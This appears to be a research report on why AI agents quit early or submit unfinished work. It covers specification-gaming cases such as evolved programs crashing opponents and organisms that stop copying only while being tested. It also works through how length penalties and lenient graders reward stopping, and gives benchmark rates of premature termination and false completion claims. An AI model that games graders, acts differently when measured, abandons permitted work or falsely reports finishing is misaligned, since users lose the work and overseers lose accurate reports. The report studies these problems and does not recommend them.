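The clearest termination exploit in the collection comes from a 1997 course at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed moves extremely far away. It won many games by outputting such a move at the start of a match. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a forfeit, so the network won by ending the game, without having to play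 well. The collection mentions no rematch under different rules. It was published 21 years after the tournament, but Risto Miikkulainen, who taught the course, is one of its authors.

In an experiment by Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed to do so fastest, and Ofria wanted to prevent their copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. They appeared dead during the test and resumed copying afterwards.

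Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The organisms kept improving by evolving to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally stopped the improvement by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The behaviour changed each time he changed the filter, so the filter very probably caused it. The organisms stopped performing the tasks while they were being measured, and only because good performance on the test would have got them deleted. They did not end or prolong an episode.

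In another case from the collection, researchers rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end, earning a perfect score. On a longer trail it would presumably have stopped too soon, with no reward for stopping early.

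### Other reports of dying and stalling

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One archived copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has about 60 entries, of which only about ten involve dying, crashing a game, or waiting. These include the Tetris and Road Runner cases and several of the evolved programs.

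A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert, using the game's score as the fitness. Instead of finishing the first level, the agent repeatedly lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and earns points for killing the enemy. Lehman and colleagues attribute the loop to a bug that keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. According to Krakovna's list, the agent does lose a life but earns enough points to get an extra one. On either account the agent has no net loss of lives and can continue until the limit of 100,000 frames. Although the agent jumps to its death, this is a stalling exploit because the jumps prolong the game.

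In a second termination exploit, several computer players in a strategy game evolved ways to crash the game. The developers were improving the players by artificial selection, and players that lost were more likely to be removed, so crashing the game was an advantage. The list cites a 2008 paper by Salge and colleagues for this case.

The entry for Go is harder to classify. A reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to "pass forever" if passing was an allowed move. Two passes in a row normally end a game of Go, so passing could have been a way to finish quickly, or equally a way to avoid finishing if the software let play continue. The entry does not describe the reward, and its source is slides from a talk.

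Some entries describe agents that avoided moving on and gained nothing from an ending. In Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. A simulated pancake-making robot threw its pancake as high as possible to maximise the time before it landed. The list also includes a version of Murphy's Bubble Bobble story in which the program deliberately dies to teleport. This is a firmer claim about the cause than Murphy's own passing remark.

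The table sets out the cases that bear most directly on dying, stalling and unfinished work.

| Case | Objective | Optimiser | Kind of exploit | Effect of changing the objective | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris paused forever | Memory values that rose in a human's game | Search with an emulator | Stalling | Murphy did not test it | First-hand paper, public code, one run |
| Road Runner deaths | Game points | Reinforcement learning | Neither: death repeats part of the level | A large penalty made deaths much rarer but did not end them | First-hand paper with measurements |
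| Empty list | Tests passed | Evolution | Neither: resembles a stub | Behaviour stopped, but the account gives no details | Talk, then a short first-hand account |
| Sleeping programs | Fitness with a limit on processor time | Evolution | Stalling | Behaviour stopped, but the account gives no details | Short first-hand account |
| Tic-tac-toe crash | Games won | Evolution | Termination | No test reported | Account published 21 years later |
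| Organisms "playing dead" | Copying speed, with a filter against faster mutants | Evolution | Neither: stops only during a test | Behaviour changed with each new filter | Detailed first-hand account |
| Q\*bert jumps | Game points | Evolution | Stalling | No test reported | Two accounts that disagree about the mechanism |
| Strategy-game crashes | Surviving selection | Evolution | Termination | No test reported | List entry that cites a paper |
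| Go passes | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | No test reported | List entry that cites slides |

### What striking cases can support

Both collections select for good stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They did check facts and made the submitters of the chosen stories co-authors, an improvement on the word of mouth that had spread most such stories. Krakovna's list takes submissions from the public. According to the thread for *Specification gaming examples in AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a number of new examples arrived after the list attracted attention.

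A single case of this kind can show that an optimiser can find an exploit when the score rewards it. It can also be decent evidence that the objective caused the behaviour, even if nobody tested a different objective, because there are few other possible causes in these systems. Murphy's program, for example, had no tendency to pause except what came from its objective and the snippets he recorded. The same inference is much weaker for a language model, because its earlier stages of training could also have caused the behaviour.

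These cases can't show how common such exploits are, because nobody counted the runs in which the program did the task or failed at it in an ordinary way. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced Krakovna's list, also restricts the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". An agent that quits early and gains nothing by it doesn't qualify. Saunders and colleagues' penalised agent, which kept dying even though this greatly reduced its reward, would not belong on the list either. Almost every entry involves an incentive because the list's definition requires one. If a language-model agent's early stop looks like one of these cases, the resemblance is very weak evidence that a reward caused it.

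Dying or crashing to end an episode is the closest match to submitting unfinished work, but it is the least supported part of the record. Both clear examples in the table involve crashing a game, and neither includes measurements or a test of a different objective. Kostrikov and colleagues' work on imitation learning is better evidence that learning agents end episodes to improve their score.

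## How language-model training can reward stopping

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which each token is an action, including the token that ends the run. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to stop in situations where stopping led to high scores, so the general stopping rule applies.

### The stopping rule for a language-model agent

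Suppose that the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent that stops now passes with probability $p_{\text{now}}$. If it carries on until the work is finished, it passes with probability $p_{\text{later}}$. There is a risk $q$ that the system cuts it off first, which scores zero, and the extra work costs $c$ in length penalty. Stopping now scores better on average if

$$p_{\text{now}} > (1-q)\,p_{\text{later}} - c$$

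or, with the terms rearranged, if

$$c + q\,p_{\text{later}} > p_{\text{later}} - p_{\text{now}}$$

In the second version, the left-hand side measures the penalties and risk of doing the remaining work, and the right-hand side measures how much that work improves the chance of passing. Both probabilities are for passing the grader, which may be quite different from the probability of having done the task.

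| Situation | $p_{\text{now}}$ | $p_{\text{later}}$ | $q$ | $c$ | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader, length penalty | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Stop |
| Stricter grader, same penalty | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Continue |
| Lenient grader, no penalty or risk | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | Continue |
| Lenient grader, some risk of a cut-off | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.585 | Stop |
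| Nearly hopeless task, length penalty | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | Stop |

The first two rows differ only in how often the grader passes unfinished work. The lenient grader passes it 60% of the time, so finishing adds 0.05 to the expected score but incurs a penalty of 0.1. The stricter grader passes it 10% of the time, so finishing adds 0.55 with the same penalty.

With no length penalty or cut-off risk, a lenient grader creates little or no incentive to stop, as the third row shows. The exception is when further edits might break work that would already pass, since $p_{\text{later}}$ can then be lower than $p_{\text{now}}$. Even a grader that passed everything would only leave the agent indifferent, and training would then preserve whatever stopping habits the model already had. But leniency makes the choice very sensitive to small penalties or risks. With no length penalty, a cut-off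 risk of about 8% is enough to make stopping the better choice under the lenient grader, compared with about 85% under the stricter one.

In the last row, the agent has no chance of passing if it stops now and a 5% chance if it keeps trying, but the added length penalty is larger than the expected reward from that chance. The penalty therefore rewards giving up, even without a lenient grader, whereas in the first row it rewards handing in unfinished work that will probably pass.

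A designer can remove the incentive to give up by applying the length penalty only to runs that pass. A failure then scores zero however long it took, so trying can never score worse than quitting with nothing. This doesn't remove the incentive to hand unfinished work to a lenient grader. If finishing takes 0.1 off the reward for a pass, continuing in the first row is worth 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, which is still less than the 0.6 for stopping.

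If the grader checks only the final state of the files or the database, the agent's honesty doesn't affect any of these numbers. An agent that falsely claims to have finished would get the same score as one that admits work is missing.

$p_{\text{later}}$ also depends on the model. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an unfinished coding run as the probability that it will pass if the current policy continues. That probability is low for a weak model, as it was for the Road Runner agent. The incentive to quit can therefore disappear as the model improves, provided it still tries the hard part often enough to improve.

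### An agent that does nothing

Some graders pass an agent that has done no work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers by looking up and changing records in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them. The impossible tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

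An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks, less than the 38% it would have passed by doing nothing. In the stopping rule, $p_{\text{now}}$ was therefore 0.38 before the first step and $p_{\text{later}}$ was 0.35, so stopping was better even without a penalty or a risk of being cut off.

These figures are averages over all tasks, and on any single task doing nothing either passes or fails. An agent that could recognise the impossible requests would score best by leaving the database unchanged for those and working on the rest, which is what a competent agent should do anyway. The grader is flawed because it gives the same score to an agent that checked the fare rules and refused as to one that never replied. This matters most for weak agents, and on the retail tasks the 6% pass rate is too low to make doing nothing a good strategy for any agent.

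Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. When a task's correct answer is "N/A", the judge model accepts an empty reply. τ-bench can also reward excessively long replies, because it grades a few tasks by searching the agent's reply for a piece of text. An agent that dumps the entire database into its reply passes those tasks.

There is no clear sign that anyone has closed the do-nothing loophole, so it is safest to assume that it remains open. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, audited and patched the simulated customers when it released a successor, τ²-bench, and later released a broad set of fixes to the original airline and retail tasks. *tau2 bench*, a mirror of the project's notes, reports more than 75 fixes, including corrections to wrong expected actions and impossible constraints, and recommends a default set of tasks that matches the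 original structure. A Princeton leaderboard page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and points to a version without them. As described, these repairs address faulty tasks and simulated customers, and none would make an empty response fail when the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

τ-bench is a test, and Zhu and colleagues did not train an agent on it to see whether it would learn to stay silent. A training environment that graded impossible tasks in the same way would have the same flaw, however, and a weak model could then earn more by doing nothing than by trying.

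### Learning from a group of attempts

A difference in score affects a model only through the training algorithm. Many recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the standard formula for the advantage of attempt $i$, where $r_i$ is its reward:

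$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The algorithm applies this single advantage value to every token in the attempt, including the stop action. A positive value makes those tokens more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely.

If all the attempts in a group fail and score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages quitting. Such groups are common in hard tasks. Yao and colleagues trained a coding agent with a reward of 1 or 0 from the final tests, and had to discard or resample 34.3% of the groups because every attempt had received the same reward. They also point out that an outcome reward gives the same zero to a run that reproduced the bug and found the right module as to one that browsed unrelated files.

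When every attempt at a task fails, a length penalty still gives shorter attempts higher rewards. Suppose four attempts fail after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.011. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The algorithm therefore strongly reinforces the shortest failure, although its reward was only 0.03 higher than that of the longest.

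For comparison, a lone success among four attempts with no length penalty has an advantage of about +1.73, so the shortest failure receives more than three-quarters as much reinforcement as that success would. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller would produce the same four advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size.

The effect almost vanishes if one attempt succeeds. If the 4,000-token attempt passes and the others fail, the rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and 0.96. The success then has an advantage of +1.73, and the three failures get −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60. The model learns to do what the long, successful attempt did, and training discourages the three failures almost equally despite their different penalties. The incentive to fail quickly is therefore concentrated in tasks that the model almost never solves.

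Larger groups make this less common. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, every attempt fails in about 81% of groups of four, but in only about 19% of groups of 32.

A short failed attempt may come from an agent that gave up, or from one that tried the same wrong approach as the other attempts in fewer words. GRPO reinforces whatever the shortest attempt did, and quitting is a very easy way to keep an attempt short, but not the only way.

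Two common changes to the algorithm weaken the effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend removing the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The four failures would then have advantages of only +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, while a lone success would have +0.75. *DAPO* discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Because the filter uses correctness, a length penalty cannot bring an all-failed group back into training. A recipe that discarded only groups with identical rewards would keep the group, because the penalty makes the rewards differ.

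### How recipes charge for length

Developers add length penalties because long outputs are expensive and reinforcement learning often makes outputs longer. A penalty can reward giving up, depending on how it treats wrong answers.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives its length reward in full. For each attempt the training computes

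$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the lengths of the attempts in the same group. A correct answer receives $\lambda$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives $\lambda$ if it is negative and zero otherwise. The training then multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

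A wrong answer therefore earns no bonus for being short, but it can avoid a penalty. With the four failures from the earlier example, the length rewards would be 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. Training subtracts the group's mean, about −0.17, from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The two shortest failures score above average and the longest well below, by amounts that depend on the length reward's weight, so Kimi k1.5's recipe pushes mildly towards shorter failures.

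Other parts of the recipe discourage stopping early. At first, the developers trained without the length penalty because it could slow early progress, so they presumably avoided applying it when the model failed most often. They also removed any question that a model could guess correctly within eight tries without reasoning, which reduces the reward for answering at once.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises Kimi k1.5's design for encouraging shorter wrong answers, and warns that models may exploit the reward by being brief. It favours rewarding brevity only in correct answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also does this, and gives every wrong answer a reward of zero regardless of length. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards therefore remain tied and the model learns nothing from them. As the stopping rule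 shows, this protects against rewarding models for giving up, but not against a grader that marks unfinished work as correct.

Another approach multiplies the reward by a length-dependent factor instead of subtracting a penalty. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes one such method, GR³, which rescales each reward according to the output's length relative to the group average. If failures score exactly zero, rescaling leaves them at zero, so this method also gives quick failures no advantage. The rescaling can still be too strong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that with a strong setting, outputs became much shorter but the model's ability improved little over the base model.

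### What happens to runs that hit a limit

Training also sets a hard limit on the length of each attempt, and developers must decide how to treat an attempt that reaches it. If they count it as a failure, the risk $q$ in the stopping rule gives the agent a reason to finish early, even with work left to do.

*DAPO* tried two alternatives in training a model to solve maths problems. One is a gradual penalty for length, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls in a straight line to −1 at the limit of 20,480. The total reward is this penalty plus +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5.

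This penalty also applies to wrong answers, so late in a run a model can score higher by giving up. Consider a model that has used 16,384 tokens without finding the answer and would need all its remaining tokens to have a chance $p$ of finding it. Giving up now scores −1. Carrying on scores 0 if the answer is right and −2 if it is wrong, for an average of $2p - 2$. Giving up therefore scores higher on average when $p$ is below one half. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty with a much lower threshold of 4,096 tokens, and also applies it to wrong answers.

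These incentives apply only near the limit, so they cannot explain why an agent would stop after using a small fraction of its budget, unless it learned a habit of stopping from long runs and carried it over to short ones.

*DAPO*'s other alternative is to mask attempts that hit the limit, so that their tokens cause no update to the model. The aim is to avoid punishing sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking removes the risk of a cut-off as a reason to stop early, but it can favour running into the limit. In a group with some successes, a submitted wrong answer has a negative advantage while a cut-off attempt has no effect, so a model that is likely to fail anyway does better to keep going until the system cuts it off.

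In a comparison in *VL Norm* (2025) using a small model on a number puzzle, masking led to the longest outputs and the gradual penalty to the shortest, which fits this analysis. The paper suggests that outputs were longest with masking because it left overlong ones unpunished.

DeepSWE, an openly published coding agent, extends masking to agent runs. According to its model card, *DeepSWE Preview*, training masks any run that reaches the maximum context length, spends 20 minutes generating, or uses up the permitted number of steps. Together AI says the agent gets a positive reward only if it submits a final answer and passes all the tests. The agent therefore earns nothing for doing part of a task unless the tests don't cover the missing part, and it has no incentive to submit just because time is running out. This should make early stopping less attractive than it would be if cut-off runs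 were scored as failures.

### A bias towards longer failures

Some training methods unintentionally make failures longer. The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this pushes the model towards longer wrong answers, because each token in a long failure is discouraged less. For example, an advantage of −1 discourages each token ten times as strongly when spread over 1,000 tokens as over 10,000. Among correct answers, short ones get stronger reinforcement per token.

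This bias discourages early quitting when training has no length penalty and gives every failure in a mixed group a negative advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that it may explain part of the steady growth in output length that other researchers had interpreted as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm, so the bias is not unique to GRPO.

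The size of this effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but is considerably stronger in a variant called GSPO. The balance also depends on task difficulty. Outputs tend to get shorter on tasks the model usually gets right and longer on tasks it usually gets wrong.

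With a length penalty, the same division by length can favour short failures. In the example with four failures, the shortest has an advantage of 1.34 spread over 1,000 tokens, and the longest has an advantage of −1.34 spread over 4,000. Each token of the shortest failure is therefore reinforced four times as strongly as each token of the longest is discouraged. The penalty and the bias have to be judged together. Dr. GRPO, the corrected algorithm from Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the division by both length and standard deviation.

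### Recipes for training agents in 2026

Most of the recipes above were designed for models that write one long answer. An agent takes many turns, and its budget may limit tool calls or steps as well as tokens.

NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, part of the recipe for its Nemotron 3 Super model, trains an agent to repair real code repositories. The agent makes 32 attempts at each task, with up to 200 turns and 3,600 seconds per attempt, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 based on the repository's tests. The recipe also filters overlong outputs. An agent trained this way has little reason to stop early unless incomplete patches can pass the tests.

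Budget-aware training can create a much stronger reason to stop. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budgets at every turn and compared several ways of rewarding them. On AppWorld, the agents could end a run by calling `complete_task`. Rewards were not discounted, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget and the penalties.

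Three of the rewards show how much the details matter:

- Gate: a success within budget scores 1, and everything else scores 0.
- Gate-Neg: the same, except that any run over budget scores −1, even if it succeeds.
- Linear-Cost: the agent pays for resources from its first action, whether or not it succeeds.

Under Gate, an agent can never gain by giving up with nothing done, because trying and failing also scores zero. Under Gate-Neg, quitting can be the better choice because exceeding the budget scores −1. Suppose an agent that continues has a 20% chance of exceeding its budget, and a 20% chance of success if it doesn't. Continuing is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.04, so quitting is better. Linear-Cost favours quitting whenever the chance of success is worth less than the resources needed to pursue it, as in the last row of the table.

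Lamb and colleagues attribute Gate-Neg to Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's 2026 model, and Linear-Cost to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If this is right, at least two recent models were trained with rewards that could favour a quick failure over further effort. The link is slightly less direct for Kimi K3, because its developers trained separate expert models for different levels of effort and then trained one model to imitate them. The final model could have learned to quit from an expert without being trained on the penalty itself.

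In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets best, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have made the Gate-Neg agents hesitant near the limit. The paper's measure of keeping to the budget also counts failed runs, so an agent can do better on it by giving up as well as by working efficiently.

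Yao and colleagues change the incentive differently. During training, they halt each coding run after 40 turns and have a model score the unfinished work against task-specific criteria, such as whether the agent found the relevant code and checked its edits. This lets the training distinguish promising failures from aimless ones, but the score reflects how promising the work looks at turn 40, not whether the agent would have finished. The score and the final tests ranked pairs of runs the same way only 60.9% of the time.

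Training only on the first 40 turns also gives an agent no direct feedback on later decisions to stop, so its behavior at those points must come from earlier training or carry over from what it learned about the first 40 turns. When Yao and colleagues trained on complete runs instead, the runs averaged about 60 turns.

### Unpublished rewards

The published recipes show that language-model training can either reward or discourage stopping early, but they don't show which incentives shaped the agents in commercial use, whose training rewards remain mostly private. In 2025 *DAPO* stated that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had left out key details of how the models were trained. Some developers have since published more, but the available recipes come largely from makers of open models and academic or corporate research teams, and may not be typical.

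A published formula also omits much of the information needed to apply the stopping rule. How often a grader passes unfinished work depends on its tests and tasks, and how often a length penalty decides the outcome depends on how many groups contain only failures. Two laboratories could use the same formula and give their agents opposite incentives if only one had thorough tests.

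## What benchmark traces show about when agents stop

A trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's run, shows when the agent stopped, what it had finished by then and how much of its budget remained. It does not include training rewards. Published figures for early stopping range from under 2% of runs to more than half of failures, largely because each study counts something different.

### Stopping as tasks get longer

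Liu and colleagues built SkillHorizon to study what happens as the same kind of work gets larger. Software generates tasks in seven simulated business settings, such as logistics, finance and documentation. A rule-based program then completes each task with the same tools the agents will have, which proves that the task is possible. The task's size is the number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. The 1,050 tasks are divided equally among five size bands, from at most 64K tokens up to 1M. Five models each attempted every task once, for a total of 5,250 runs.

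Each run had an allowance of tool calls based on what the rule-based program had needed:

$$B = R + \lceil 0.5A \rceil$$

Here $R$ is the program's total number of calls and $A$ is the number that carried out business operations. If 800 of the program's 1,000 calls were operations, the agent could make 1,400 calls. Successful agents typically needed about 1.1 times as many calls as the program, so they rarely came close to the limit.

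The average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% in the smallest band to 46.8% in the largest. Of the 2,826 runs that failed, 2,558 ended because the agent submitted a final answer, and only 169 used up the allowance. Agents are very unlikely to have submitted by accident. They had been told that a final answer is not a progress update, and to end the run they had to submit a second time, after a prompt that asked whether they were sure and warned that they could do nothing afterwards.

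Liu and colleagues looked for the most obvious early stops by counting failed final answers where the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and had more than half of its allowance left.

| Task size | Failed final answers with full measurements | Early stops | Share of those failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
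| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The increase does not depend much on the threshold. The share in the largest band is 58.9% if the threshold is 40% of the allowance instead of half, and 47.5% if it is 60%. But the measure leaves out agents that stopped much closer to finishing. In another 656 runs, the agent met at least three-quarters of its goals but not all of them, although in some of these it may have run out of calls.

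The models differed in how often they stopped early. In the smallest band, neither Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so by this measure. In the largest, 83.0% of Gemini's measured failures were early stops, and its failed answers met a median of 1.2% of the goals and left a median of 96.1% of the allowance unused. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 48.1%, with medians of 17.1% and 53.9%. Liu and colleagues give separate stopping figures only for these two models, but subtracting them from the total leaves 137 early stops in 335 failures, or 41%, for Grok 4.6, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash together. Early stops made up 74% of all Gemini runs in the largest band, 42% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 22% of the other three models' combined.

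Gemini's decline is hard to explain by a lack of skill, because the larger documentation tasks mostly repeat the same procedure (look up the sources, compute the contents, get them approved and publish) on more pages. Gemini completed 86.7% of the pages in the second-largest size band but 32.8% in the largest. Grok 4.6 completed every page at every size. In a logistics task from the largest band, Grok 4.6 handled all 256 bookings in 3,571 calls and recovered from 170 tool errors.

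The agent that delivered 11 of 81 pages was GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the largest documentation tasks. It had used 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls, and the harness had not yet compressed any of its history, so it can't have stopped because a summary had dropped part of the job. Across comparable groups of runs, those without compression completed 37.0% of their goals and averaged 303 calls, while those with compression completed 71.3% and averaged 1,159. A run that stops early may never grow long enough to need compression, so this difference doesn't mean that compression helps.

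An agent can leave more of its allowance unused on one task than on another without making fewer calls. An agent that always stopped after 172 calls would use all of a 172-call allowance but only a tenth of a 1,715-call one. Tasks in the largest band require roughly 10 to 20 times as many operations as those in the smallest. When GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a failed answer, it had typically used 91% of its allowance in the smallest band and 46% in the largest, so it probably made several times as many calls on the large tasks, though the increase was not in proportion to their size. Gemini's figure fell from 82% to 4%, which suggests that it made no more calls on the large tasks than on the small ones. These are rough estimates from medians over a changing mix of tasks.

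### Early exits under a time limit

Running out of time was a much more common failure in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks. The time limit was 90 minutes. The tasks include reproducing published experiments, repairing data pipelines and playing games. A grader checks several parts of each task and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, and a run passes at 0.95 or above.

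Li and colleagues sorted 660 unresolved runs by how they ended. In 518 of them, or 79%, the agent was still working when time ran out. In 124, or 19%, the agent stopped by itself. The other 18 ended in errors outside the agent's control.

The breakdown appears to omit 72 failed runs. Seventeen models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, of which 50 passed, so there should be 732 failures, but the breakdown covers only 660. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, failed 33 tasks, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 39 each. Leaving out Grok 4.5 and either of the other two would account for all 72 missing runs, so the breakdown probably covers 15 of the 17 models, although the paper doesn't say so. Early exits would make up 17% of all failures if none of the missing runs were early exits and 27% if all of them were, and timeouts would be the most common ending in both cases.

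Li and colleagues identify 14 of the early exits as "false finishes", defined as stopping with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from Moonshot AI, stopped at 0.92 on a task to speed up a database program. Seven models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left.

That one task accounts for half of the 14 cases, and the agents in those cases may not have stopped too soon. The task has 70 stages in which the agent reads documents and submits answers. An agent that answered every stage and got some of them wrong could score 0.85 with nothing obviously left to do. Perhaps it should have rechecked its answers, but failing to do so is quite different from delivering 11 pages out of 81.

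The score at which agents quit also varied by model. Early exits had a mean score of 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code and 0.42 for MiniMax M3, but only 0.11 for the older Kimi K2.6. Li and colleagues conclude that K2.6 abandons tasks with most of the work still to do, but its average may rest on very few runs. The 124 early exits were spread over some 15 models, an average of about eight per model. K2.6 probably had fewer, because its runs lasted 92.5 minutes on average, about the full time limit. Five of its runs also scored between 0.75 and the pass mark, so it did not generally quit with little done.

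### What counts as premature termination

Neither benchmark requires an agent to say that it has finished. SkillHorizon's measure uses the share of goals met and the share of the allowance left, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* uses the score and the time. Under Li and colleagues' definition, an agent would count as a false finish if it stopped at 0.80 and openly listed what it had failed to do, but not if it stopped at 0.10 and announced complete success. In this report's terms, both studies measure stopping with work undone, without separating false finishes from open abandonment.

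*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) counts claims of completion. In one experiment, eight models worked through 12 scenarios six times each. The model had to end its messages with a tag naming the current stage of the task, and the harness used this tag to decide whether to continue. Only 1.6% of runs, about 9 of 576, ended because the model reported completion too early. Another 22.7% ended because the model left out the tag. A log of early endings would include both kinds of run, even though the model had not decided to stop in the second kind.

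In the same study, Wang and colleagues report much higher figures for τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks in a mode without a simulated customer, where the model works alone and ends the run by calling `done`. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended 63 of 114 tasks this way with a score of zero, and GPT-5.5 ended 30. In one case the task required an internet speed of at least 200 Mbps, and the agent called `done` after measuring 27.5 Mbps. But a zero score means only that the task failed, and the agent might have made an earlier mistake that it had no way of noticing.

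Other studies assign labels by reading the trace. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. One is premature termination, which means ending before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives. Another is failing to recognise when to stop. Li and colleagues describe a similar distinction in the analysis of traces from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of shorter command-line tasks. That analysis groups premature termination with weak checking and missed final checks as verification failures, and counts missed termination conditions as execution failures.

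An agent can receive these labels even if it has no budget left. Filing premature termination under verification also suggests that the agent would have continued if it had checked its work properly. That fits an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished but not one that knows what is missing and gives up, yet both would receive the same label.

Software logs can add to the confusion. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 let some signal from the model end the run, often a message without a tool call. They separately examined the code of OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, which records a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call. OpenHands has another status for stuck agents, but a model that only pauses to describe its progress gets the status meant for success.

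| What the study counts | Budget left? | Claim of completion? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed final answers with little done (Liu and colleagues) | More than half | Not required | 2.4% to 54.0% of failed final answers |
| Early exits (Li and colleagues) | Some time | Not required | 19% of 660 failed runs |
| False finishes (Li and colleagues) | Some time | Not required | 2% of the same runs |
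| Stops on a false report of completion (Wang and colleagues) | Not considered | Required | 1.6% of all runs |
| Calls to `done` with a score of zero (Wang and colleagues) | Not considered | Only the call itself | 26% and 55% of tasks |

### Why the rates differ

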